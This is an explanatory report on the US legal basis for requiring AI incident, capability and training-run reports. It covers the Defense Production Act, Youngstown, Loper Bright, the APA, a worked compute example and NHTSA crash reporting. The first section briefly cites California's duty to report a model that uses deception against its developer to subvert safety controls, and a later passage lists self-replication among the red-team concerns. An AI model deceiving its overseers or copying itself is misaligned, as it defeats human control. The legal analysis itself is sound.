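# Legal Authority to Require AI Incident and Capability Reports, and the Limits on Executive Action

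## What a reporting mandate is and where its legal force comes from

A reporting mandate is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, to give specified information to a government body. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades. Governments now want similar reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The reports would cover when a company is training a very large model, what the model can do, and when it has caused harm. The companies hold nearly all of that information and have commercial reasons to keep much of it private, so a government needs legal power to require them to report it.

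In the United States, the power to require reports from AI companies almost always comes from a statute. A president can choose whether to apply an existing statute to these companies, but has little power to compel them to report without one.

Most countries are at an early stage in setting up AI incident reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

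### Three kinds of report

An incident report describes an event involving an AI system that caused harm or nearly did. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires a developer to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert safety controls, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer must report this even if nobody was harmed. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident more narrowly, as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, such as injury, loss of property, a violation of rights or the breakdown of a critical service. Under a definition like that, the developer would not have to report the deceptive model until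 it had caused harm.

A capability report covers what a model can do, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes one such result. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos and concluded that it could, with some reliability, run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take humans 20 hours. If a law had required Anthropic to send such a result to a federal agency, the submission would have been a capability report.

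In a training-run report, a developer tells the government that it is training, or plans to train, a model above a set size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to require such reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. The reports were to cover the training itself and the security around it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains. The order also called for capability reports, in the form of results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

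A training-run report needs some definition of "very large", and lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold. This is a count of the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's number is 10²⁶. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to get there, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take about 116 days. The count does not stop when the first round of training ends: La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that California includes the computing a developer spends on later fine-tuning and modification. (Some thresholds apply to a cluster of chips instead, and measure how many operations it can perform each second.)

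The compute threshold measures how much computation goes into training, which is only a proxy for a model's abilities. It is convenient because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until there is a model to test. However, a more efficient training method can produce the same abilities while staying below the threshold. Some definitions avoid this problem because they are based on ability directly. The World Internet Conference sets no compute figure, and President Trump's order of June 2026 calls for classified tests of a model's cyber skills.

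Crossing the compute threshold in the 2023 order triggered a report, while California uses its threshold mainly to determine which companies its law covers. The six main obligations that the National Law Review lists for the California law do not include a duty to notify the state of a training run.

### The chain of authority

A federal reporting mandate gets its legal force through a series of steps. The Constitution gives Congress power over a subject, such as interstate commerce. Congress then passes a statute on that subject that either requires reports directly or delegates the power to require them to the president or an agency. If the power is delegated, the agency uses it to issue a rule or survey that obliges companies to report. The last step is a penalty for companies that do not comply. If a necessary step is missing, the government can only request reports.

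Nuclear safety law illustrates how a statute gives a reporting mandate legal force. One federal statute requires notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a licensed facility contains a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, and it leaves the Commission to define such a defect by regulation. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) cites this provision as an example of an express delegation. The statute also sets a civil penalty for people who knowingly fail to give notice. Congress has passed no comparable statute for frontier AI, and much of the argument therefore concerns older, more general statutes.

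An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It binds a private company only through a power that a statute or the Constitution grants. For example, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president obtain information from any person. An earlier executive order had passed that power to the Commerce Department, and Biden's 2023 order told the department to use it. The department said it had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024. The 2023 order never named section 705, so the Institute for Law & AI had to infer the legal basis from the order's wording and the department's later statements.

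A final rule is one level further down. An agency issues it after a public procedure, and it binds everyone it covers until the agency changes it or a court cancels it. A one-off survey is at the same level, but the agency collects the information only once. The Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey defense-related industries, and the Institute for Law & AI describes these surveys as snapshots of an industry at a particular time. The 2023 order was unusual in requiring reports on an "ongoing basis".

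Voluntary agreements are not part of the chain of legal authority. The leading developers already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, test their models, and a developer that stops breaks no reporting law. The possibility of a mandate still has some influence, because companies may cooperate to avoid one. Ball and Frazier tell developers that a voluntary framework is their best chance of avoiding a mandatory one.

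At the state level, the legislature can authorize a state agency to require reports from companies. The legislature does not need a power listed in the federal Constitution to do this, but valid federal law can displace the laws it enacts.

### What a president can do without Congress

The standard test for presidential power comes from a 1952 dispute over steel mills. With American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union announced a strike, and President Truman issued an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to take control of the mills. Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act, which let a president order strikers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts. The mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them.

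Lawyers remember *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* chiefly for Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done about the subject. Jackson called the grouping somewhat over-simplified, but it remains the usual starting point for analyzing presidential power.

The first category covers acts that Congress has authorized, expressly or by implication. Here the president's power is at its maximum, and whoever challenges the act bears the burden of persuasion. An order to collect AI reports under section 705 belongs in this category if section 705 covers such reports, which is disputed. Critics of the 2023 order said that the Defense Production Act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI presents no national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both arguments legally dubious, though it conceded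 that open-ended reporting in peacetime raised troubling questions of executive overreach. Ball and Frazier are more skeptical of the statute, but they were writing about an order that would go well beyond reporting and make developers hand over the model itself for vetting. No lawsuit had tested the 2023 order when the Institute wrote, and the order's rescission then removed the reason to bring one.

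In the second category, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on abstract theory. An order demanding incident reports that no statute authorized or prohibited would fall in this category. The president would have to rely on the Constitution alone, and would find little support in Jackson's opinion. Jackson read the clause that vests "the executive Power" in the president as covering the powers listed after it, not every power a government might use. He would have allowed a Commander in Chief the widest latitude against the outside world, but not in a domestic struggle between industry and labor. A demand for an American company's test results is a domestic action, even if fear of a foreign cyberattack prompted it. A president might still win in a grave enough emergency, but that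 would be a poor foundation for a permanent reporting system.

The third category covers acts that conflict with the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president can then rely only on presidential powers under the Constitution, minus any that Congress holds over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had provided three statutory methods for such situations and Truman had used none of them. An AI reporting order could fall into this category if Congress passed a law limiting what agencies may ask of developers and the president ordered them to ask for more. A presidential order to stop collecting a report that Congress requires would also fall into it.

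### How courts read a delegation

The legality of an order in Jackson's first category depends on the words of a statute, so it matters greatly who interprets them. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, often favored the government. A court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency in charge, even if the court would have read the statute differently.

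In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright*. It held that courts must use their own independent judgment to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency simply because a statute is ambiguous. The Court reasoned that every statute has a best reading, which courts must find.

Agencies still have discretion where the best reading of a statute is that Congress meant to leave them a choice. The Supreme Court's examples include statutes that tell an agency to define a term, let it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The reviewing court then decides the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. An agency's interpretation can still help persuade a court, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted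 and has kept to it since.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information deemed "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act, which appears to grant real discretion. But agencies have used it mostly for one-time surveys. A claim that it also supports permanent reporting by AI developers cannot rely on long, consistent practice, and a court would owe the claim no deference.

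A second rule, the major questions doctrine, requires the government to point to clear authorization from Congress before it uses a statute to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" as permission to force a nationwide move away from coal. In 2023 it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

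The most recent case, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned a president's own orders. President Trump had declared national emergencies and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation. Six justices held that the statute authorizes no tariffs, but they split on the reason. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception for emergency statutes. They stressed that no president had found a tariff power in the statute in half a century, and that the tariffs involved far more money than the earlier cases. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Three justices dissented.

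A plain reporting duty probably would not need explicit authorization from Congress. It requires a company to provide information but leaves it free to train and release what it likes, and it costs very little compared with a tariff on imports from every trading partner. Roberts's Supreme Court opinion also relied heavily on the fact that tariffs belong to Congress's taxing power, which a reporting duty does not involve. The legal risk grows if the government attaches consequences to the report, such as forbidding release until an agency has completed a review. The mandate would then start to look like a licensing system for an entire industry, and a court would expect Congress to have clearly authorized it. The lack of historical precedent would also count against the government.

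How courts will rule is harder to predict when national security is involved. Roberts acknowledged that Congress may intend to give presidents considerable flexibility in that field, and he limited his reasoning on foreign affairs to tariffs. The dissenters would have gone further in the president's favor. No majority settled how the doctrine applies when a president uses a defense statute to gather information.

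### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

Even an agency with clear authority can lose in court because of how it acted. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. For most binding rules, it requires notice and comment, which means the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones before it acts.

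Rulemaking takes time. The Supreme Court (2025) recounted in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule in 2019 on what e-cigarette makers had to put in their applications, and issued the final rule in October 2021. By then the agency had already begun to decide applications without the rule, because a court had set a deadline. After a two-year delay, a rule on frontier AI could describe a generation of models that developers have already replaced. Unless Congress has required a rule, agencies may generally avoid this delay by developing standards through individual orders. Companies subject to those orders are then likely to complain, as the e-cigarette makers did, that the agency did not tell them the standard in advance.

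The APA also lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this standard, courts check whether the agency looked at the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found to its choice. The review is narrow, and a judge who would have chosen a different policy may not impose it. An agency that wanted incident reports within 72 hours would have to explain why it chose that deadline, but it would not have to prove that it was the best one.

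Administrations impose and withdraw reporting duties, so the rule on how agencies may change position matters here. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated isolated expletives in broadcasts, then decided to treat them as indecent. A lower court required it to show why its original reasons no longer held. The Supreme Court found no basis for that requirement. An agency that changes position must show that it knows it is doing so and must have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones.

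The agency has to explain more when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or when people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. In the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court restated this rule and tied it to the concern that an agency should not mislead the people it regulates. The Court found no improper change in what the FDA had said about scientific evidence, so a company can't win just because it feels misled.

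Suppose an agency finds that large training runs threaten national security and requires reports on them. If a new administration wants to drop the requirement, the agency may do so if the statute leaves it the choice. But it cannot silently ignore the rule while the rule is still in effect. If the agency now says that the runs pose no threat, it must address its earlier finding.

### What is in force in December 2026

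So far, very little of this law imposes a standing duty on frontier developers. Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, but only California's is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal arrangements for frontier models are voluntary. The June 2026 order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework for early government access to some models. The table leaves out foreign law and general safety statutes that may also apply to AI products.

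| Arrangement in the United States | Status | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | Mandatory | California statute (SB 53) |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the same office | Mandatory | California statute (SB 53) |
| Model testing by CAISI | Voluntary | Developers' consent |
| Framework for early federal access to covered frontier models | Voluntary | Executive Order 14409 and developers' consent |

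## The Defense Production Act as a basis for reports on training runs and capabilities

The federal government has only once required frontier developers to report their training runs, and it relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The best-known provisions of the 1950 Act let the president put defense orders ahead of commercial ones and help companies pay for new production capacity. Section 705 supports those powers by letting the government find out what industry can do.

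### What the government can demand

Section 705, printed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may also require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department holds this power under Executive Order 13603 of 2012 and has delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

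The main limit on this power is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. A general aim of protecting consumers from bad chatbots would not qualify, because the Act does not deal with consumer protection. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power "includes" collecting information for industry studies of how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The word "includes" suggests that other uses are also permitted, but these studies are the safest use because Congress named them.

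The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The part of the definition that the Commerce Department quoted in its 2024 proposal for AI reporting (Federal Register, 2024) covers military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". A further sentence, which the department left out, adds emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. That sentence would have helped the department's case, because a model that can break into corporate networks is an obvious threat to power grids and hospitals.

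Congress attached two conditions to the power. Before the government demands anything, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. The second condition matters more for AI now than it did in 2024, because CAISI's voluntary tests and California's risk summaries already supply some of the data. A developer could object to a federal demand for data that CAISI already had, but the objection would be weak if CAISI had tested only some of the developer's models or examined only some of the risks.

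Under the survey rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security has posted for companies, the bureau sends a letter with a deadline, and the company must give a complete answer by then. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks. The bureau may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year, so a newly founded AI laboratory might not have to answer. A private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. The rules also define "person" to include universities and other organized groups, so an outside testing group could not refuse to answer because it had promised a developer secrecy.

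If a company does not answer, the bureau can issue a subpoena. The government can then ask a federal district court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000. A $10,000 fine is negligible to frontier developers, which spend billions of dollars on computing, so the main deterrents are contempt and the risk that an executive goes to prison.

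Section 705(d) protects companies that report by forbidding the government to publish or disclose information that the president deems confidential or that the company has asked to keep confidential. The bureau goes further and treats every survey response as confidential. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to report. The government may disclose the information only if the president, or now the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense.

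This protection suits reports full of trade secrets, but it makes section 705 a poor basis for a public incident database. When aviation regulators learn of a cracked part on one aircraft, they can warn every airline that flies the same model. But if a section 705 report showed that a common training method had produced a dangerous model, the bureau could not share the report with other developers without first making a formal determination about the national defense.

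### How the Act changes notice and comment

Section 709 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4559) exempts regulations issued under the Act from the APA's rulemaking procedures and sets a similar but shorter procedure instead. The agency must publish the regulation in the *Federal Register* and give the public at least 30 days to comment. It must then consider the comments and publish written responses with the final regulation.

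The provision therefore keeps most of notice and comment, but it sets a minimum comment period of 30 days, while the APA sets none. The APA also lets an agency with good cause skip advance comment, even for a permanent rule. Section 709 allows this only for a temporary regulation, and only if the agency finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make the usual steps impracticable. The agency must publish that finding and take comments before the regulation becomes final. A president worried about an imminent model release could impose a reporting duty this way within days, but would still have to go through public comment to keep it.

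Section 709 exempts rules issued under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which contain the APA's procedures. It does not mention the APA's judicial review provisions, which come later in the same title. On the plain text, then, a company could still challenge a final reporting rule as arbitrary and capricious.

Even the shorter procedure does not apply to a survey, because a questionnaire sent to named companies under existing regulations is not a new regulation. The survey must still pass the White House budget office's review of data collections, which a later section covers. This is why the Commerce Department could question AI developers within three months of Biden's order but took almost a year to propose a standing duty to report.

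### From the 2023 order to the proposed rule

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, dated October 30, 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from two groups. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to do so, had to report on four subjects:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how they were protected;
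- the results of red-team tests and any steps taken to improve them;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11, 2024, the department proposed a rule to make the reporting continuous, as the order had asked, with comments due by October 11, the 30-day minimum. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it never took effect. The proposed rule remains the most detailed federal plan for reports on training runs and capabilities, and a future administration would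 probably start from it.

The proposal in the Federal Register had two triggers for reporting. One was a training run using more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second and networking between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second. The department left models trained mainly on biological sequence data to a separate survey. Those models had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

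Several drafting choices widened the duty. "Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning counted. One multiplication combined with one addition counted as two operations, which followed industry convention and prevented a company from halving its total by counting the pair as one. The duty also applied to any run above the threshold, whether or not anyone expected the military to use the model.

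A company would report in two stages. It would first email a short notice each quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. The notice would list reportable activities planned for the next six months and, according to the department's explanation, those of the quarter just ended. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 calendar days. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer clarifying questions.

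The proposed rule required these questions to address the order's four subjects but allowed them to cover others. In its explanation, the department said it wanted red-team results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, and whether it could find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The rule did not require a company to run any of these tests, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication would have had nothing to report on it.

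The rule also did not require prompt notice of accidents. The bureau could have asked about accidents in its follow-up questions, but a quarterly cycle is far too slow for an emergency. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents addresses a need that the federal proposal largely did not address.

The department expected the burden to be small. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. In a notice renewing its general permission to run surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an ordinary industrial survey takes 8 to 14 hours per response, for a total of 308,000 hours a year across 28,000 respondents. An AI developer would thus have spent roughly 30 times as long as a typical survey respondent,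 but the AI program would have added less than 2% to the bureau's total.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to buy 120,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and to connect them with networking above the speed limit in the rule. Their combined peak is

120,000 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

This exceeds the cluster threshold of 10²⁰, so acquiring the cluster is reportable even if the developer never trains a large model on it. The threshold uses the theoretical maximum, so the developer cannot avoid reporting by running the chips slowly.

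For the training run, actual speed matters. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% utilization is a reasonable assumption. The cluster then performs 4.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, and the time needed to reach the training threshold is

10²⁶ ÷ (4.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.08 million seconds, or about 24 days.

Suppose the cluster arrives on August 1, training starts on September 1, and the run crosses the threshold around September 25. If the developer had made these plans by early April, the proposed rule would have produced the following schedule. The dates for the answers depend on when the bureau sends its questions, and the table assumes the bureau takes about two weeks to send them. The July notice could also lead to further questions.

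| Date | What the developer must send |
|---|---|
| April 15 | Notice of the planned cluster and training run, both due before October 15 |
| May 31 | Answers to questions received on May 1 |
| July 15 | New notice covering plans up to January 15, including the same cluster and run |
| October 15 | Notice covering the cluster and run of the past quarter, and any plans up to April 15 |
| December 1 | Answers to questions received on November 1, including red-team results for the trained model |
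| January 15 | Notice of new activity, or a statement that there is none |

If the developer did nothing reportable after that, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The last confirmation would be due in July of the year after next, almost two years after the run.

The government would learn about this run more than four months before it began, which is the main strength of the six-month look-ahead. But the government would not learn what the finished model could do until the red-team results arrived, about nine weeks after the run crossed the threshold, and nothing in the proposed rule would stop the developer from releasing the model before then.

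A run that the developer decides on between reporting dates can also cross the threshold before notice is due. If the developer already has the cluster and decides on April 20 to begin a run five days later, the run reaches 10²⁶ operations around May 19, but the next notice is not due until July 15. This would have been rare in 2024 because large runs usually take months to plan, but it becomes more likely as computing power grows. A cluster ten times as large, at the same utilization, would reach the threshold in about two and a half days. A future rule could prevent this by requiring notice a set number of days before a run begins.

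### Does section 705 reach this far?

Supporters of the government's authority start with the text of section 705, which covers "any person", expressly mentions reports and regulations, and leaves what is necessary or appropriate to the president's discretion. They can also cite decades of practice. In the background material for its *U.S. Air Force Supply Chain Survey and Assessment*, the bureau counted more than 60 industrial surveys and assessments since 1986. These covered more than weapons, and the bureau's archived list of *industrial base assessments* includes studies of biotechnology, textiles and assistive technology for people with disabilities.

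The Trump administration still uses this power. In November 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, and the bureau launched a survey of additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), based on the War Department's release, reports that the survey relies on section 705 and will go to about 500 manufacturing entities. It is meant to find out why qualifying printed parts for military use is so expensive and slow. The questions cover capital spending, machine use, supplies of powder and other feedstock, and software, according to the trade site 3DPrint.com's *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*. The answers are supposed to guide military purchasing, common standards and investment.

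This survey plainly fits the Act, but whether the AI rule does is less certain. Critics argue that safety oversight is not defense production, that continuous reporting is not a study, and that a court would want clearer authorization from Congress.

The department's justification in the Federal Register answers part of the objection about safety. The department noted that makers of aircraft, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, which the military already buys, were using AI, and that more general models could improve all of these products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate development. This is a conventional industrial-base question, and it supports both the training-run reports and the cluster reports, since the authority to ask about stocks of metal powder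 surely extends to stocks of chips.

The department then argued that a model must be reliable and secure before the armed forces can depend on it. An unreliable model could cause a fatal accident, and an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. The department concluded that the government needed to know how companies tested and guarded their models. This argument is also reasonable. Critics separate safety from production too sharply for this kind of information, because industry's ability to supply a product includes its ability to supply one that works. The bureau has looked at similar problems before. In 2010, it published an assessment of counterfeit electronics in the defense supply chain.

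The argument is weakest on misuse. The department wanted to know whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, or could copy itself, even if the armed forces had no plan to use that model. It reasoned that the results would show whether the defense industrial base needed investment to counteract such dangers, or whether adequate safeguards against theft and misuse were in place. The first reason connects to powers in the Act, since the chapter's contents in the U.S. Code (2023) include loans to private businesses and measures to strengthen domestic capability. But a biological red-team test is only distantly related to a decision about industrial investment. A skeptical judge might conclude that the department wanted to supervise the developers and found an industrial reason afterward.

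The department could have made a stronger case by relying more directly on homeland security and critical infrastructure, both of which Congress included in "national defense". Section 705 would still require a link to administering the Act, and a danger to national security does not create that link by itself. None of the uses the department listed involved blocking or licensing a model. This helped its legal position, but it also means the government would have needed other authority to act on an alarming report.

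The objection about studies is stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations define a survey as a request for information that supports both an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". The proposed rule provided for an "ongoing assessment" but did not describe any resulting study. The reporting would also have run under the bureau's general clearance for industrial surveys. When the bureau sought to renew that clearance in 2025, it listed the frequency of collection as "On Occasion", which is hard to reconcile with quarterly reports for as long as a company remains in the business.

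The use of individual answers also differed. On its page for a survey of pharmaceutical ingredients, the Bureau of Industry and Security assures companies that it will use their forecasts only for aggregate, statistical purposes, and that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. For AI, the department planned to determine which models were secure enough for defense products, which looks more like inspecting suppliers than studying an industry.

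Supporters have a good reply to some of these objections. The sentence about industry studies, added in 2003, is only part of section 705. An older, broader sentence allows the president to require reports by regulation for any purpose connected with administering the Act, and it doesn't limit how often. The bureau's definition of a survey comes from its own regulations, which it can amend. The proposed rule would have added a separate section for "on-going reporting". If an industry changes every few months, the government may need to assess it continually to have useful information.

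The condition on scope and purpose is harder to avoid because it comes from the statute. The proposed rule let the bureau ask about any activities or risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". A developer could argue that such an open-ended inquiry had no defined scope. The department could have met much of this objection, while losing little information, by publishing its full list of questions, committing to a yearly study, and setting an end date that it would have to justify extending.

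A court is unlikely to demand clearer authorization under the major questions doctrine, because the department estimates the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, spread over at most 15 large companies. But even without the doctrine, a court could rule against the government by reading section 705 for itself and deciding that Congress meant it for industrial surveys.

A one-time survey of frontier developers about their chips, planned training runs and security would very likely survive a challenge. A standing rule limited to those subjects would have a fair chance. The government would be most likely to lose if it required indefinite reporting of every dangerous capability, with open-ended questions. No court has ruled on any of these, and these estimates depend heavily on how much weight a judge would give to past practice, which concerned surveys of a different kind.

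### An authority that keeps expiring

Section 705, like most of the Act's powers, expires on a fixed date unless Congress extends it. That date is now December 11, 2026. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the deadline from September 30. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

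It was the third short extension in less than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that a law of November 2025 moved the act's expiration date from September 30, 2025, to January 30, 2026. The 2026 update adds that the annual defense authorization act then moved it to September 30, 2026. The November law came too late to prevent a lapse. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025.

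Two bills would extend the Act for longer. The House version of the next defense authorization act, which passed 216 to 212, would renew it through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act by five years and make other changes. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 5. Government funding also runs out on December 11, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists several possible outcomes for the year-end negotiations, including another temporary funding measure into January or March 2027 with narrow extensions of other programs. Another brief renewal of the Act and another lapse are therefore both quite possible.

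It is unclear whether the president can still use section 705 if the Act lapses. The section lets the president obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which seems to preserve the power after a lapse. However, the Congressional Research Service does not include section 705 in its list of sections exempt from the expiry date, and a note under the section in the official code refers readers to the expiry provision.

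One way to reconcile the two is to read the two-year period as time to deal with matters that arose before the Act lapsed, such as investigating whether companies obeyed earlier orders. The next section of the Act fits that reading because it preserves prosecutions and lawsuits over violations committed before the expiry date. A company that willfully ignored a survey in November could still face charges in January. A new demand for information would be much riskier for the government, because section 705 ties each demand to administering the Act, and the Act's main powers would no longer exist.

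A short lapse may only delay a one-time survey, but it is a more serious problem for a quarterly reporting duty. If the 2024 proposal had become final and stayed in force, the notice due on October 15, 2025, would have fallen during a lapse, and developers could have argued that they did not have to file it. The next notice would be due on January 15, 2027, five weeks after the current expiry date.

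## Other federal statutes that already compel reports

Several federal statutes with no expiry date also compel companies to report. Congress wrote most of them for a particular field, such as road safety or medicine, and these cover AI only where it is used in that field.

### Crash reports for automated driving

The Standing General Order on automated driving is the most complete working example of AI incident reporting in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, first issued it in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate but require a human driver to pay full attention throughout.

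NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, relies on 49 U.S.C. 30166(g)(1)(A), which lets the agency require any person, "by general or special order", to file reports or answer specific questions. Under federal vehicle safety law, driving software is motor vehicle equipment, and manufacturers must recall equipment with a dangerous defect. NHTSA uses the crash reports to look for such defects, so its demand for information supports a duty Congress has already imposed. The Commerce Department had no comparable duty to cite when it sought AI developers' biological weapons tests under section 705.

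An order of this kind can take effect quickly because it binds each company once NHTSA serves it. NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA (2021) recorded that the White House budget office approved the data collection the next day.

The order now has two reporting tiers and a duty to update.

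| Report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day report | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, also a tow-away | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Monthly report (automated driving systems only) | A lesser crash likely to cause more than $1,000 of property damage, or less damage if the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |
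| Update to a five-day report | Materially new information in any of nine fields on the form | 15th of the following month |

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged during it or in the 30 seconds before it. The company has notice as soon as it receives information about the crash from any source, including an unverified press report.

If a robotaxi hits a cyclist on March 3 and its operator learns of the crash that day, the operator must report it by March 8. If the robotaxi instead scrapes a parked car and does $600 of damage, the operator has until April 15. If another driver runs into the robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the operator does not have to report the crash. If the vehicle were instead a car steered by a Level 2 system, its maker would not have to report either $600 crash.

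A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties are a much stronger financial incentive than the $10,000 fine under section 705. The Justice Department can also sue to compel an answer.

NHTSA also publishes most of what it receives, whereas the Commerce Department keeps section 705 responses confidential. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The exception for the narrative is significant because that part is the most likely to show what the system did wrong.

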